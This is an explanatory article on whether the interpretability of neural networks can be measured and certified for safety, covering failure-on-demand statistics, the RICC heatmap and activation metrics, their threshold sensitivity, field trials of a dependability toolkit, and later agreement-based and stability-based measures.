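# Whether the interpretability of neural networks can be measured and certified for safety

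## What must a property have before it can be certified?

In machine learning, interpretability is how far a given group of people can understand what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Many authors and some official rules use the word "explainability" instead, sometimes for the same idea and sometimes for a narrower one. Safety engineers care about interpretability because manufacturers want to put neural networks into cars, aircraft and medical devices, where an authority often has to approve a system before the public depends on it. Some engineers want to treat interpretability as a dependability attribute, which is a property, like reliability, that helps justify trust in a system. Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 to score it alongside robustness, completeness and correctness. Whether this can work depends on what certification requires of any property and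 on what kind of property interpretability is.

### Why nobody can review a network line by line

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Numbers called weights govern those steps, and a modern network may have millions or billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the outputs match the right answers on a large collection of examples.

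For conventional aircraft software, engineers write requirements, programmers write code to meet them, and reviewers trace every line of code to the requirement it serves. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, explains how learning breaks this link between code and requirements, using the example of a runway detector. No one can write down every way a runway may look in every light and weather, through every sensor with its own bias, so developers collect millions of images to complete the requirements. No single weight in the finished network corresponds to a requirement, so a reviewer cannot use tracing to show that the network does all it should, or that it does nothing else.

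Deep networks are hard to interpret even when their weights are available. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, object to the phrase "black box" because anyone who has the network can read its weights, and researchers understand the arithmetic. In a simple linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, age and schooling each have their own weight, so a reader can see what each contributes. In a deep network, each weight affects the output only in combination with many others, and the reader has no obvious way to get from the weights to the reason the network mistook a cat for a dog.

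### Certification and its evidence

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements. Rushby (2011) writes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the purpose of safety certification is to assure society that a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm, and that every form of it is essentially scrutiny of an argument from evidence to claims about safety.

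In some industries the applicant has to write that argument out as a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for British defence projects, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case can be closely tailored to an unusual system, but its quality depends on the people who write and review it. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless. For aircraft software, the applicant usually has to meet a list of objectives in a standard instead. The committees that wrote the list presumably had an argument for why meeting it makes aircraft safe, but Rushby observes that they generally did not record it.

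The evidence comes in two kinds. Product evidence is about the system itself, such as test results or a mathematical proof about its code. Process evidence is about how people built it, such as the developers' qualifications, the coding rules they followed and the reviews they held. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants both. In its guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR tells its inspectors to look for "production excellence" from specification to commissioning, and then for a thorough examination of the finished system by an independent team.

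Process evidence is easier to collect but harder to interpret. In his slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby summarized the unspoken reasoning of process-heavy standards: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried." DO-178B, the aviation guidelines in force when he wrote his 2011 paper, partly supports this. It set 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 65 for the next level down, although the tolerable failure rates for the two levels differ by a factor of a hundred. Rushby still thought the guidelines effective, because investigators had not yet attributed any crash in passenger service to software error (the Boeing 737 MAX crashes came later), but he gave part of the credit to the industry's caution and its habit of learning from accidents.

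### Probability of failure on demand

Certifiers can handle the probability of failure on demand (pfd) with more confidence. This is the chance that a system fails when it is next needed, and it suits equipment that waits for an emergency, such as the protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes how engineers at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, put the software of the station's primary protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

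The reasoning behind such a number is short. If the true pfd is p and the trials are independent, the system survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose a tester wants to rule out a pfd of p or worse with confidence c. A system that bad would produce a spotless record with probability (1 − p)^n at most, so the tester needs enough trials to push this figure down to 1 − c:

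(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole trial. For p = 0.0001 and c = 95%, the top of the fraction is ln 0.05 = −2.99573 and the bottom is ln 0.9999 = −0.000100005. The answer is 29,956 trials without a single failure. Raising the confidence to 99% raises it to 46,050. These are realistic targets, if demanding ones: ONR treats 0.0001 as the best pfd that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system, and reads a "conservative" estimate as one with 95 to 99% confidence.

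The 95% means that a system with a pfd of 0.0001 or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. Concluding that this particular system has a 95% chance of being good enough would also require a prior belief about the system. An operator also cannot treat the bound as if it were the pfd. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, call that reading dangerously misleading, because the remaining doubt covers every worse value, up to a system that always fails.

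They also ask what should happen when a trial fails. Fixing the fault and rerunning the same test would be too lenient, because a poor system with unlimited attempts will eventually pass by luck, and an early failure is evidence against the quality of the whole system. For a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, their Bayesian rule initially requires 4,602 trials without failure. If the thousandth trial fails, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 without failure.

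The formula holds only if trials are independent, the system and its conditions of use match those tested and stay the same, and someone can recognise every failure. A reactor protection system nearly meets these conditions because operators reset it after each shutdown, real demands are far apart in time, and the right response to a simulated accident is nearly always to shut down.

The measure still applies to neural networks, but its assumptions are harder to meet. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) shows that the pfd of an image classifier is its error rate, with each possible input weighted by how often it occurs in use. But successive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so a million frames amount to far fewer than a million independent trials. The system also changes when the network is retrained,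 as do the conditions when the car is moved to another country. Zhao and colleagues list these among the open problems. A theorem in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) partly addresses the problem of independence by letting assessors check how well a claimed confidence holds up when independence is in doubt.

### Four tests for a certifiable property

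To use pfd, people must first agree on what counts as a failure, and reaching that agreement can take work. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) ran 10,000 simulated accident scenarios through the control system of an experimental loop in an Idaho test reactor. The first run produced 27 late shutdown signals and 964 early ones, and they could not say with confidence which of these were failures. They recalibrated the equipment, set a time window for a correct signal and reran all the scenarios. The second run produced 45 late signals and 16 early ones, all of which the team traced to small inaccuracies in the input and output hardware. Anyone can apply the written criterion, though a sceptic may dislike anomalies that disappear on analysis.

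That makes the measurement repeatable. A second laboratory testing the same system on the same scenarios should get the same count of failures, within a margin for chance calculated from the formula.

A certifiable property also has a justified threshold. The best-known threshold in aviation is a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Rushby explains that the calculation assumes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. It also assumes that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. If none of those hundred failures is to occur in the life of the whole fleet, each can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour. The assumptions are crude, and modern fleets are much larger, but the assumptions are explicit,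 so a critic can challenge each one. The target at Sizewell B was far less strict because the reactor had other lines of defence, including a simpler protection system that used no software.

Finally, pfd has a known link to harm. If a plant needs its protection system once in ten years and the system has a pfd of 0.0001, the system will fail in an emergency about once in 100,000 years. Halving the pfd halves that frequency, so anyone can calculate how much a better score improves safety.

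Certifiers accept much evidence that falls short of this. One DO-178B objective for the most critical software uses a coverage measure called MC/DC, which records how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the branches of a program. It has a definition, a measurement and a pass mark, but its link to harm is a matter of judgement. Rushby finds at least three purposes it might serve, none of them written into the guidelines: thorough testing, forcing engineers to write detailed requirements, and exposing code that no requirement calls for. Authorities disagree even about failure rates for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the aviation standard does not let assessors use rates inferred from a program's assurance level as they would use hardware failure rates, whereas IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends probabilistic testing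 at its most demanding level. So a property with a weak link to harm may still be used in certification, provided that experience or argument compensates for the weakness. It is hard to see how a property with no agreed definition could be used, because the other three tests would have nothing to apply to, and the definition is the first difficulty for interpretability.

### The kinds of interpretability

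People use the word "interpretability" for at least two situations. In one, the model is transparent by design, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow how it works. In the other, the model is too complicated for that, and a separate method computes a post-hoc explanation after training. A common type is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. For an image, these numbers can be shown as a heatmap. Ward and Habli (2020) point out in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* that the difference matters for safety, because a transparent model can be understood directly, while post-hoc explanations are often approximations. Someone therefore has to assess their faithfulness, which is how accurately they describe what the model computes.

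Either kind may concern a single decision (a local explanation) or the behaviour of the whole model (a global one). Vidot and colleagues list four groups in aviation who might need an explanation: designers, certification authorities, pilots and accident investigators. A designer looking for faults can use material that would be useless to a pilot with seconds to decide whether to trust a warning. When an explanation is needed also varies. Ward and Habli note that a doctor may need one with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to supply one only after an incident. They distinguish understanding that helps to prevent future harm from understanding that establishes what went wrong.

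The best-known analysis of the confusion is Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He found that researchers at the time regularly called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. They also wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some sought trust, others clues about causes, and others fair decisions. Lipton concluded that the word covers several distinct properties.

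He divides transparency alone into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Other researchers use "simulatability" more broadly, for how well a person who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and step has its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For example, engineers may be able to prove that the procedure will settle on a single solution.

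A model can have one of these without the others, so Lipton rejects the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Training a linear model is well understood, but no one can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind, and a small neural network may be easier to follow than a large decision tree. Even a single weight can mislead. The people at greatest risk of flu are likely to get the vaccine, so the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

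Post-hoc explanations are just as varied, and include sentences, pictures, heatmaps and lists of similar past cases. They are detached from the model's workings, which lets them inform people without reducing its accuracy. Lipton valued that benefit but distrusted the detachment. He describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game while another learned to produce commentary like that of human players. The commentary could sound plausible whether or not it described the reasons for the moves. Heatmaps have a different weakness, because changing one pixel may produce a very different map.

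He argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have steered that care away from patients who depended on it. The model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, but a person who could see what it had learned about asthma might have stopped it. The link to harm is clear here only in hindsight. If interpretability is valuable mainly for catching problems that nobody thought to measure, it will be difficult to derive a threshold for it in advance and justify that threshold the way the aviation figure is justified.

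Lipton asked that anyone who uses the term "interpretability" fix a specific definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state what it is for and produce evidence that it achieves this. Saying only that a network is interpretable fails that standard. A more specific claim would be that radiologists who see a heatmap notice more of the network's errors than radiologists who do not. This states what the heatmap is for, and an experiment could test whether it works.

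## How did interpretability become a proposed safety attribute, and how was it scored?

Interpretability entered the certification debate as a substitute for tracing requirements to code, as engineers do with conventional software. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) at fortiss, Bavaria's state research institute, asked what could replace that tracing for neural networks. They had self-driving cars in mind.

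Cheng and colleagues saw three aims behind existing standards: a valid specification, an implementation that people can understand, and an implementation that meets the specification. Tracing requirements to code serves the second aim. For neural networks, they proposed to serve it by tracing neurons instead. A neuron is one of the small units of calculation that make up a network, and engineers usually call it active when its output is above zero. Reviewers would want to know under what conditions each neuron becomes active, such as whenever a vehicle is in the left lane.

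MC/DC, aviation's measure of branch coverage in testing, was just as hard to carry over to neural networks. If the neurons use a smooth function, the network has no branches and a single test satisfies the measure. If they use the common ReLU function, which outputs zero for every negative input, each neuron is a branch and the number of combinations grows exponentially, so full coverage is impractical. Cheng and colleagues therefore turned to formal verification, in which a program proves that a property holds for every input within stated limits.

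Cheng and colleagues tried this on networks that suggest manoeuvres for a car on a motorway, using 84 inputs about its speed, the vehicles around it and the road. When there is a vehicle on the left, the network must not suggest moving left quickly. In that situation, the highest leftward speed was 0.47 metres per second for one network and 2.11 for another trained on the same data. For the largest network, the program ran out of time looking for the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second. They gave no such figure for understandability, and reported only that techniques such as deconvolution, which traces a neuron's activity back to parts of an image, had partially achieved it.

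### Four attributes and eight metrics

A year later, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, now including a researcher from the car-parts maker Denso, proposed metrics in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018). The paper named four dependability attributes: robustness, interpretability, completeness and correctness (RICC). A robust network withstands distorted or maliciously altered inputs. Completeness means that the training data cover all important scenarios, and correctness means that the network perceives without errors. The paper described interpretability as understanding important aspects of what a network has learned, which is a looser requirement than knowing what each neuron stands for.

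They proposed eight metrics for the four attributes and assigned three of them to interpretability. They also assigned each of those three to other attributes: interpretation precision to correctness, occlusion sensitivity covering to robustness, and the neuron activation pattern metric to both robustness and completeness. A better score could therefore mean that people understand the network better, or only that the network has improved in some other way.

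### Two ratios from one heatmap

To compute interpretation precision for a pedestrian, an engineer runs the network on an image and notes the probability it gives to "pedestrian". The engineer then covers a small patch of the image, runs the network again and records the new probability. Repeating this with the patch in every position produces an occlusion heatmap, in which each pixel holds the probability recorded when the patch was at that position. A low value marks a part of the image that the network relied on. If the network also draws several boxes around objects, the engineer uses the highest probability of the correct class among the boxes that substantially overlap the true box.

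Next the engineer chooses a probability threshold. Every heatmap pixel with a value below it is "hot", so the hot pixels are those where the patch did the most damage. Someone must already have traced the pedestrian's outline, which shows at which positions the patch covers at least part of the person. The metric is the share of hot pixels that lie at those positions:

interpretation precision = hot pixels on the object / all hot pixels

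In the paper's example, five of the nine hot pixels lie on the human figure, so the score is 5/9, or about 0.56. The other four lie on the background, which suggests that the network recognises the person partly by the surroundings. Cheng and colleagues also tried the metric on a street scene. They found that the network identified a red car mostly by the car itself, while many of the hot pixels for a person in front of the car lay outside the person. When engineers find hot pixels outside the object, Cheng and colleagues advise testing the same kind of object in other settings and adding training images with more varied surroundings.

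Occlusion sensitivity covering uses the same heatmap, threshold and outline. It has the same numerator but divides by the size of the object:

occlusion sensitivity covering = hot pixels on the object / all pixels on the object

The figure in the example occupies 30 pixels, so the score is 5/30, or about 0.17. A low score is better, because a high one means that small obstructions in many places could hide the person from the network. All five hot pixels are on the head, and if that happened in many images, engineers should test whether the network still detects people whose heads are hidden.

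The two scores share a numerator, so they are not independent evidence. Dividing 5/9 by 5/30 gives 30/9, the size of the object divided by the number of hot pixels. A network that needed to see every part of the person and nothing else would score 1 on both metrics, which is the best possible precision and the worst possible covering. To do well on both, a network needs a few hot pixels, all on the object. If a network were so robust to small obstructions that no patch pushed the probability below the threshold, it would have no hot pixels. Its covering would be 0, the best possible score, but its precision would be 0/0 and therefore undefined.

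### Counting active neurons

The neuron activation pattern metric is based on the intuition that images of the same scenario should activate a similar number of neurons. An engineer picks one layer, feeds in images of a single scenario and groups them by how many neurons each activates. The score is the share of images that fall outside the largest group and its immediate neighbours, and calculating it requires no heatmap or outline.

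Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the engineer sorts 200 images of a straight, sunny road into ten groups by how many neurons each image activates. If 120 images activate between 41 and 50 neurons, 35 fall into each neighbouring group and the remaining ten lie further away, the score is 10/200, or 0.05. A low score means steady behaviour, while a high score is a reason to find out why the outlying images differ.

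Cheng and colleagues give little reason for counting this as interpretability, beyond its use in understanding how activity is distributed. The metric records how many neurons are active but not which ones, so two images that each activate 45 neurons count as alike even if they have none in common. The engineer also chooses the number of groups. With only two, each is the other's neighbour, so every network scores zero, the best possible score. The score also doesn't show what any neuron responds to, which the 2017 proposal was meant to reveal.

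### Moving the threshold

The threshold has a similar effect on interpretation precision. Take the example with nine hot pixels and add some hypothetical probabilities. Suppose that the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on the full image. Covering any of five positions on the head lowers it to 0.2, covering one position on the background lowers it to 0.3, covering three others on the background lowers it to 0.4, and covering anything else makes no difference. The network, the image and the heatmap then stay the same while the engineer moves the threshold:

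| Threshold | Hot pixels | Of these, on the person | Interpretation precision | Occlusion sensitivity covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 5 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/30 = 0.17 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/30 = 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/30 = 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | no value | 0/30 = 0 |

A developer could get a better score without changing the network. The size of the patch also affects the score. A larger patch touches the pedestrian from more positions, which raises that count above 30, and it usually hides more evidence, which creates more hot pixels. With many images, the engineer must also choose how to combine their scores. Cheng and colleagues allow an average, a minimum or a maximum, but an average can hide the few images on which the network relies entirely on background.

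A standard could still make the metric repeatable by fixing the threshold, the patch and the set of images, so that two laboratories would get the same score for the same network. But whoever wrote the standard would need a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.35, and the definition of the metric doesn't provide one.

### The right place and the right reason

A network can score well on all three metrics without anyone understanding it. People trace outlines and sort images into scenarios, but no step tests whether someone who sees the heatmap can predict the network's next output or spot its next mistake. The heatmap metrics measure whether the network is sensitive to the right part of the image. This is useful information about the network's behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the network uses that part of the image.

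Later work with similar ratios shows that requiring heatmaps to overlap closely with human annotations could lead an authority to object to a correct classification and accept a wrong one. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) measured this overlap using "saliency coverage", which has the same form as interpretation precision, and "ground truth coverage", which has the same form as occlusion sensitivity covering. In one of its examples, a network correctly recognised an electric locomotive although the pixels that mattered lay on the tracks around it. In another, the important pixels matched a truck clearing snow almost exactly, but the network called it a pickup when the correct label was "snowplow".

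Boggust and colleagues used the ratios to sort large collections of images and find those that deserve a closer look. A dermatologist and a machine learning researcher who tried this found reasons for doubt that they had missed when browsing by hand. A person reviews the images with low scores and decides whether anything is wrong. The choice of threshold is therefore less critical than it would be for approving a product, since a poor choice wastes some of the reviewer's time or hides some cases.

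Interpretation precision requires expensive labels, because each object needs an exact outline in addition to its class and, for a detector, its box. Public collections such as VOC2012 include outlines, but a manufacturer with its own cameras and roads would have to trace new ones. Boxes are cheaper, and Boggust and colleagues used them for many of their images, but a box around a pedestrian also contains background, so some reliance on the surroundings would count as reliance on the person. The heatmap adds computation, because the network has to run once for every position of the patch, which means 2,500 runs per image for a grid of 50 by 50 positions.

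### Why there is no pass mark

The 2018 paper sets no minimum score for a network. Cheng and colleagues wrote that a complete and validated set of metrics was still their goal, and that they had built a testing tool to find out how useful the metrics were in industrial projects. A pass mark would have been premature, since nobody had shown that networks with higher precision cause fewer accidents.

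Another of their eight metrics comes closer to measuring harm because it weights each kind of misclassification by its danger. Mistaking a pedestrian for empty background counts far more than the reverse. The interpretability metrics have no such weights, so a hot pixel on the background counts the same whether the network is using a harmless cue, such as the pavement under a pedestrian's feet, or one that will be missing when somebody crosses a motorway.

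Cheng later criticised standard metrics for object detectors on similar grounds. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) examined intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box that leaves out part of a pedestrian may score above 0.5, but a car that treats everything outside the box as free road could hit that part. A box that is much too large may score below 0.5 and still keep the car clear. They therefore started from the safety goal and called a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. To meet this definition, they proposed enlarging every predicted box by the largest factors that the training images required, which were 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height in their example.

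They then translated the argument for this remedy into logic, and the proof failed until they added the assumption that each human label surrounds the pedestrian. Interpretation precision also depends on human labels, and an argument based on it would need a further premise about how much background a safe network may use. That premise is much harder to specify than the requirement that a box contain a pedestrian.

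The best defence of the 2018 metrics is that they were tools for developers, so it is unfair to judge them as conditions for approval. Each metric came with advice on responding to a bad score, such as collecting images of partly hidden objects when covering is too high. A developer can also learn something by comparing two versions of a network at the same threshold, even if the absolute scores mean little.

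### The toolkit and its first users

The testing tool became *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), an open-source toolbox for engineers who build networks for self-driving cars. The paper presents the metrics as signs that developers have reduced uncertainty, and uses a simplified safety argument to show where each metric belongs. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, and the goals below it cover data preparation, training, testing and operation. Understanding the network's decisions is part of the training goal, along with the rate of correct answers. If the network detects objects in images, the two heatmap metrics are the evidence for that understanding. Interpretability therefore supports a claim about correctness in this argument, and is no longer a separate attribute of equal rank.

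fortiss applied a proprietary version to a component that Audi had developed for automated driving on motorways. The published account says that this helped the engineers to understand and improve the component's quality, but gives no scores. Its three worked examples concern the coverage of driving scenarios, formal verification and resistance to noise, so they do not show the heatmap metrics at work.

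*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) reports a later, fuller test of the kit by two companies. Ubotica was building a network to find signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in images of the retina. ISSD wanted a network to find pedestrians and stationary vehicles in images from road-tunnel cameras. Sahu and colleagues describe the kit as a way of interpreting networks, yet neither team used interpretation precision or occlusion sensitivity covering. Both looked at activation patterns, measured how many combinations of active neurons the images produced, and added noise to the images. Both skipped formal verification because they couldn't specify the properties to prove without knowing more about what the neurons had learned.

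The retina team learned most about the size of its network. The layer it studied had 512 neurons, each of which could be on or off, making 1,024 possible states. By the end of training, images of diseased eyes produced only 600 of them. Each neuron must account for at least one state, so only 88 neurons ever switched between on and off for these images. This suggested that much of the network was unnecessary. After the team removed 74% of it, predictions took less than half the time and overall accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 76.9%. But accuracy on images of diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, while accuracy on healthy eyes rose slightly. In a screening test, missing a disease is usually a more serious error than a false alarm.

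The developers got some idea of which features the network relied on by adding noise to the images. Gaussian noise, which blurs fine detail with random variation, cut the network's confidence by about 50% on diseased eyes and 10% on healthy ones. Scattered black and white specks cut it by about 5% on diseased eyes and 80% on healthy ones. The developers guessed that the Gaussian noise hid real lesions and that the network responded to the specks as if they were small lesions. RICC describes interpretability in terms of such hypotheses about what a network has learned, but this one came from a robustness metric.

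The kit also compares each new image's activation pattern with the patterns from training and gives a warning if none matches. In the retina project, 27 of 3,483 images had no match, although the network's average confidence on them was above 90%. Sahu and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that confidence alone cannot identify unfamiliar cases. But in their data, the warnings caught only nine of the 784 images that the network misclassified.

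Ubotica used the same comparison to explain the network's output to doctors, showing them training images whose patterns resembled the patient's so that they could agree or disagree with the network. But for 402 healthy eyes that the network misclassified as diseased, the closest patterns all came from the diseased class. The similar images would therefore have supported the mistake unless the doctor noticed that they looked different from the patient's. Sahu and colleagues do not report a trial that measured how often doctors notice this.

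In the tunnel project, activity in the chosen layer hardly varied from image to image, again suggesting that the network was larger than the task needed. Noise reduced confidence by 95% on average, so the team trained new versions on noisy images. They chose the version that performed best with camera faults, because snow and haze reach only the tunnel's ends. On 32 minutes of test video, the finished system found all 97 stationary vehicles and all 186 pedestrians, while the old system missed 19 of the vehicles and six of the pedestrians. The old system did not use a neural network, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the kit.

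Industry took up the metrics selectively. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey from German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, cites them among the ways to assess whether a safety measure works. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a review of research for the camera maker Axis Communications, first excluded the RICC paper, then included it only for its method of checking whether training data is complete.

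### Agreement with a human as a probability

Zhao and colleagues took a different route in 2020, modelling interpretability on the probability of failure on demand. They start from the explanation that accompanies a single decision and ask whether it is consistent with the explanation that a human would give. Their measure adds up the answers over all possible inputs:

I = sum over all inputs x of A(x) × Op(x)

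Here A(x) is 1 if the explanation for input x agrees with the human's and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The result is the chance that the next explanation will agree with a human's. Like a failure probability, it depends on the environment in which the network is used.

This makes statistical testing possible. If an assessor wants to show with 95% confidence that explanations agree at least 99% of the time, the tolerable rate of disagreement is 0.01, and the formula for trials without failure gives

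n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

or 299 consecutive agreements. Zhao and colleagues would go further and use Bayesian inference. They propose to verify first how far an explanation stays stable under small changes to the input, to turn the result into a prior belief about interpretability, and then to update that belief with data from operation.

A trial of this kind is harder to run than a simulated reactor emergency, because a person has to judge every explanation. If each judgement took a specialist five minutes, 299 judgements would take about 25 hours. Showing 99.99% agreement would require 29,956 judgements and about 2,500 hours. The assessor also needs a written rule for what counts as agreement before scoring each trial as a success or failure. For example, two radiologists may mark different parts of the same scan, and a heatmap may cover half of what each of them marked.

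A deeper problem is the choice of agreement as the goal. An accurate explanation of the pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as lower risk, would have shown the doctor that asthma lowered the patient's risk score, and the doctor would have disagreed. This measure would count that as a failure, although such discoveries are what make interpretability valuable for safety. A misleading explanation that left out asthma could have counted as a success. The measure rewards networks and explanations that match human reasoning, and when there is a mismatch, it does not distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a bad network.

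In their safety case, Zhao and colleagues developed the argument for reliability in detail but did not rely on the interpretability measure. They left interpretability, like the other remaining properties, as an "undeveloped goal", a box in the diagram with no argument or evidence beneath it. The formula was a sketch of how their approach might extend to interpretability.

Two of them later developed the part about stability. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) no longer needed a human judge, because it compared the heatmap for an image with the heatmaps for slightly altered copies. It counted two kinds of misinterpretation. In one, the network's answer stays the same but the heatmap changes. In the other, the answer changes but the heatmap looks the same, so a user gets no hint that anything has gone wrong. The user sets the limits for "same" and "changed", and *SAFARI* mentions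 a rule of thumb that treats a correlation above 0.6 as consistent and one below 0.4 as inconsistent.

Misinterpretations are rare among the altered copies, so random sampling would seldom find one. Huang and colleagues instead split the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of five successive steps has a probability of 0.1 once the previous step has occurred, the whole chain has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and each step's probability is easy to estimate. They found that no explanation method was the most robust against both kinds of misinterpretation. Because their score measures the stability of explanations, it is closer to something a laboratory could certify than agreement with a human is, but a stable heatmap can still be wrong.

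*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) returned to the idea of agreement. It defines a model as fully interpretable to a person if translating the model's result into human terms always gives the result that the person would have reached. Interpretability is then a matter of degree. Agreement on a sample does not guarantee agreement on unseen inputs, and checking every possible input is intractable. Zhao and colleagues' statistical approach avoids that difficulty by bounding the rate of disagreement instead of guaranteeing agreement, provided that the test inputs represent those met in use.

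### The ratios in 2025 and 2026

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) also uses the two heatmap ratios, under the names that Boggust and colleagues gave them. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained a network that turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and braking, and added a training term that encourages different parts of the network to respond to different regions of the image. They tested the network in CARLA, a driving simulator, using boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights as the human reference.

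Across four simulated towns, the share of the marked objects that the heatmap covered rose from 6–9% in the original network to 27–33% in the new one. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn read the increase as better interpretability. In the 2018 metrics, the corresponding ratio, occlusion sensitivity covering, was supposed to be low. The two readings need not contradict each other, because Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's heatmap shows where the network is active, while the 2018 heatmap shows where a small obstruction would harm its performance. But any threshold for this ratio would have to specify the type of heatmap, since even the direction of improvement depends on it.

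The other ratio, which corresponds to interpretation precision, stayed at 1% to 2%, so nearly all of the highlighted area in both networks lay outside the marked objects. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn point out that these objects fill little of each image, that a driving network also needs information from the road, and that a heatmap can highlight the relevant region and still score badly because it overlaps only part of a box. These explanations are reasonable and suggest that a precision score designed for recognising one object does not suit a network that drives.

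The study offers some evidence of a link between interpretability and safety. On one set of routes, red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, and an overall score for obeying traffic rules, in which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.63. Stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre, which Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute to the new network's higher speed. They conclude that better interpretability correlates with fewer infractions. But the change in training could have improved both interpretability and driving, so the comparison does not show that a higher interpretability score makes a network safer. It also does not show that anyone used the heatmaps to prevent an infraction.

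Work in medical imaging partly solves the threshold problem. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses "top saliency precision", the share of the most important pixels that lie inside regions marked by experts. It also uses a version that weights every pixel by its importance instead of dividing pixels into hot and cold. In the hypothetical pedestrian example, each pixel could be weighted by how far it lowers the probability. The five on the head would contribute 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 and the four on the background 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.1, so the score would be 3.5/5.6, or about 0.63, with no threshold to adjust. The score would still depend on the patch size and the experts' markings.

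Other researchers score heatmaps without a human reference. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tests faithfulness by deleting the pixels a heatmap marks as important and measuring how the detector's response changes. The resulting score depended heavily on the detector's initial confidence, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.82. A manufacturer could therefore get different scores for day and night only because the detector is less confident in the dark.

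Researchers still propose using explanations in certification, although the original metrics have fallen out of use. *Explainable AI* (2026) proposes using them for formal certification and auditing because they can show whether a system relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations. It also suggests treating inconsistent explanations as a sign that the system is uncertain. However, *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) finds no commonly agreed standards to compare explanations against. It recommends replacing human evaluation with more rigorous tests of whether explanation methods are consistent with themselves and with one another.

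*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, includes a metric that, unlike the RICC metrics, can improve only if somebody understands the model better. The metric is the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with an explanation, minus the probability without one. If people predict 60% of outputs correctly without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation scores 0.15.

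## How else is the quality of an explanation measured?

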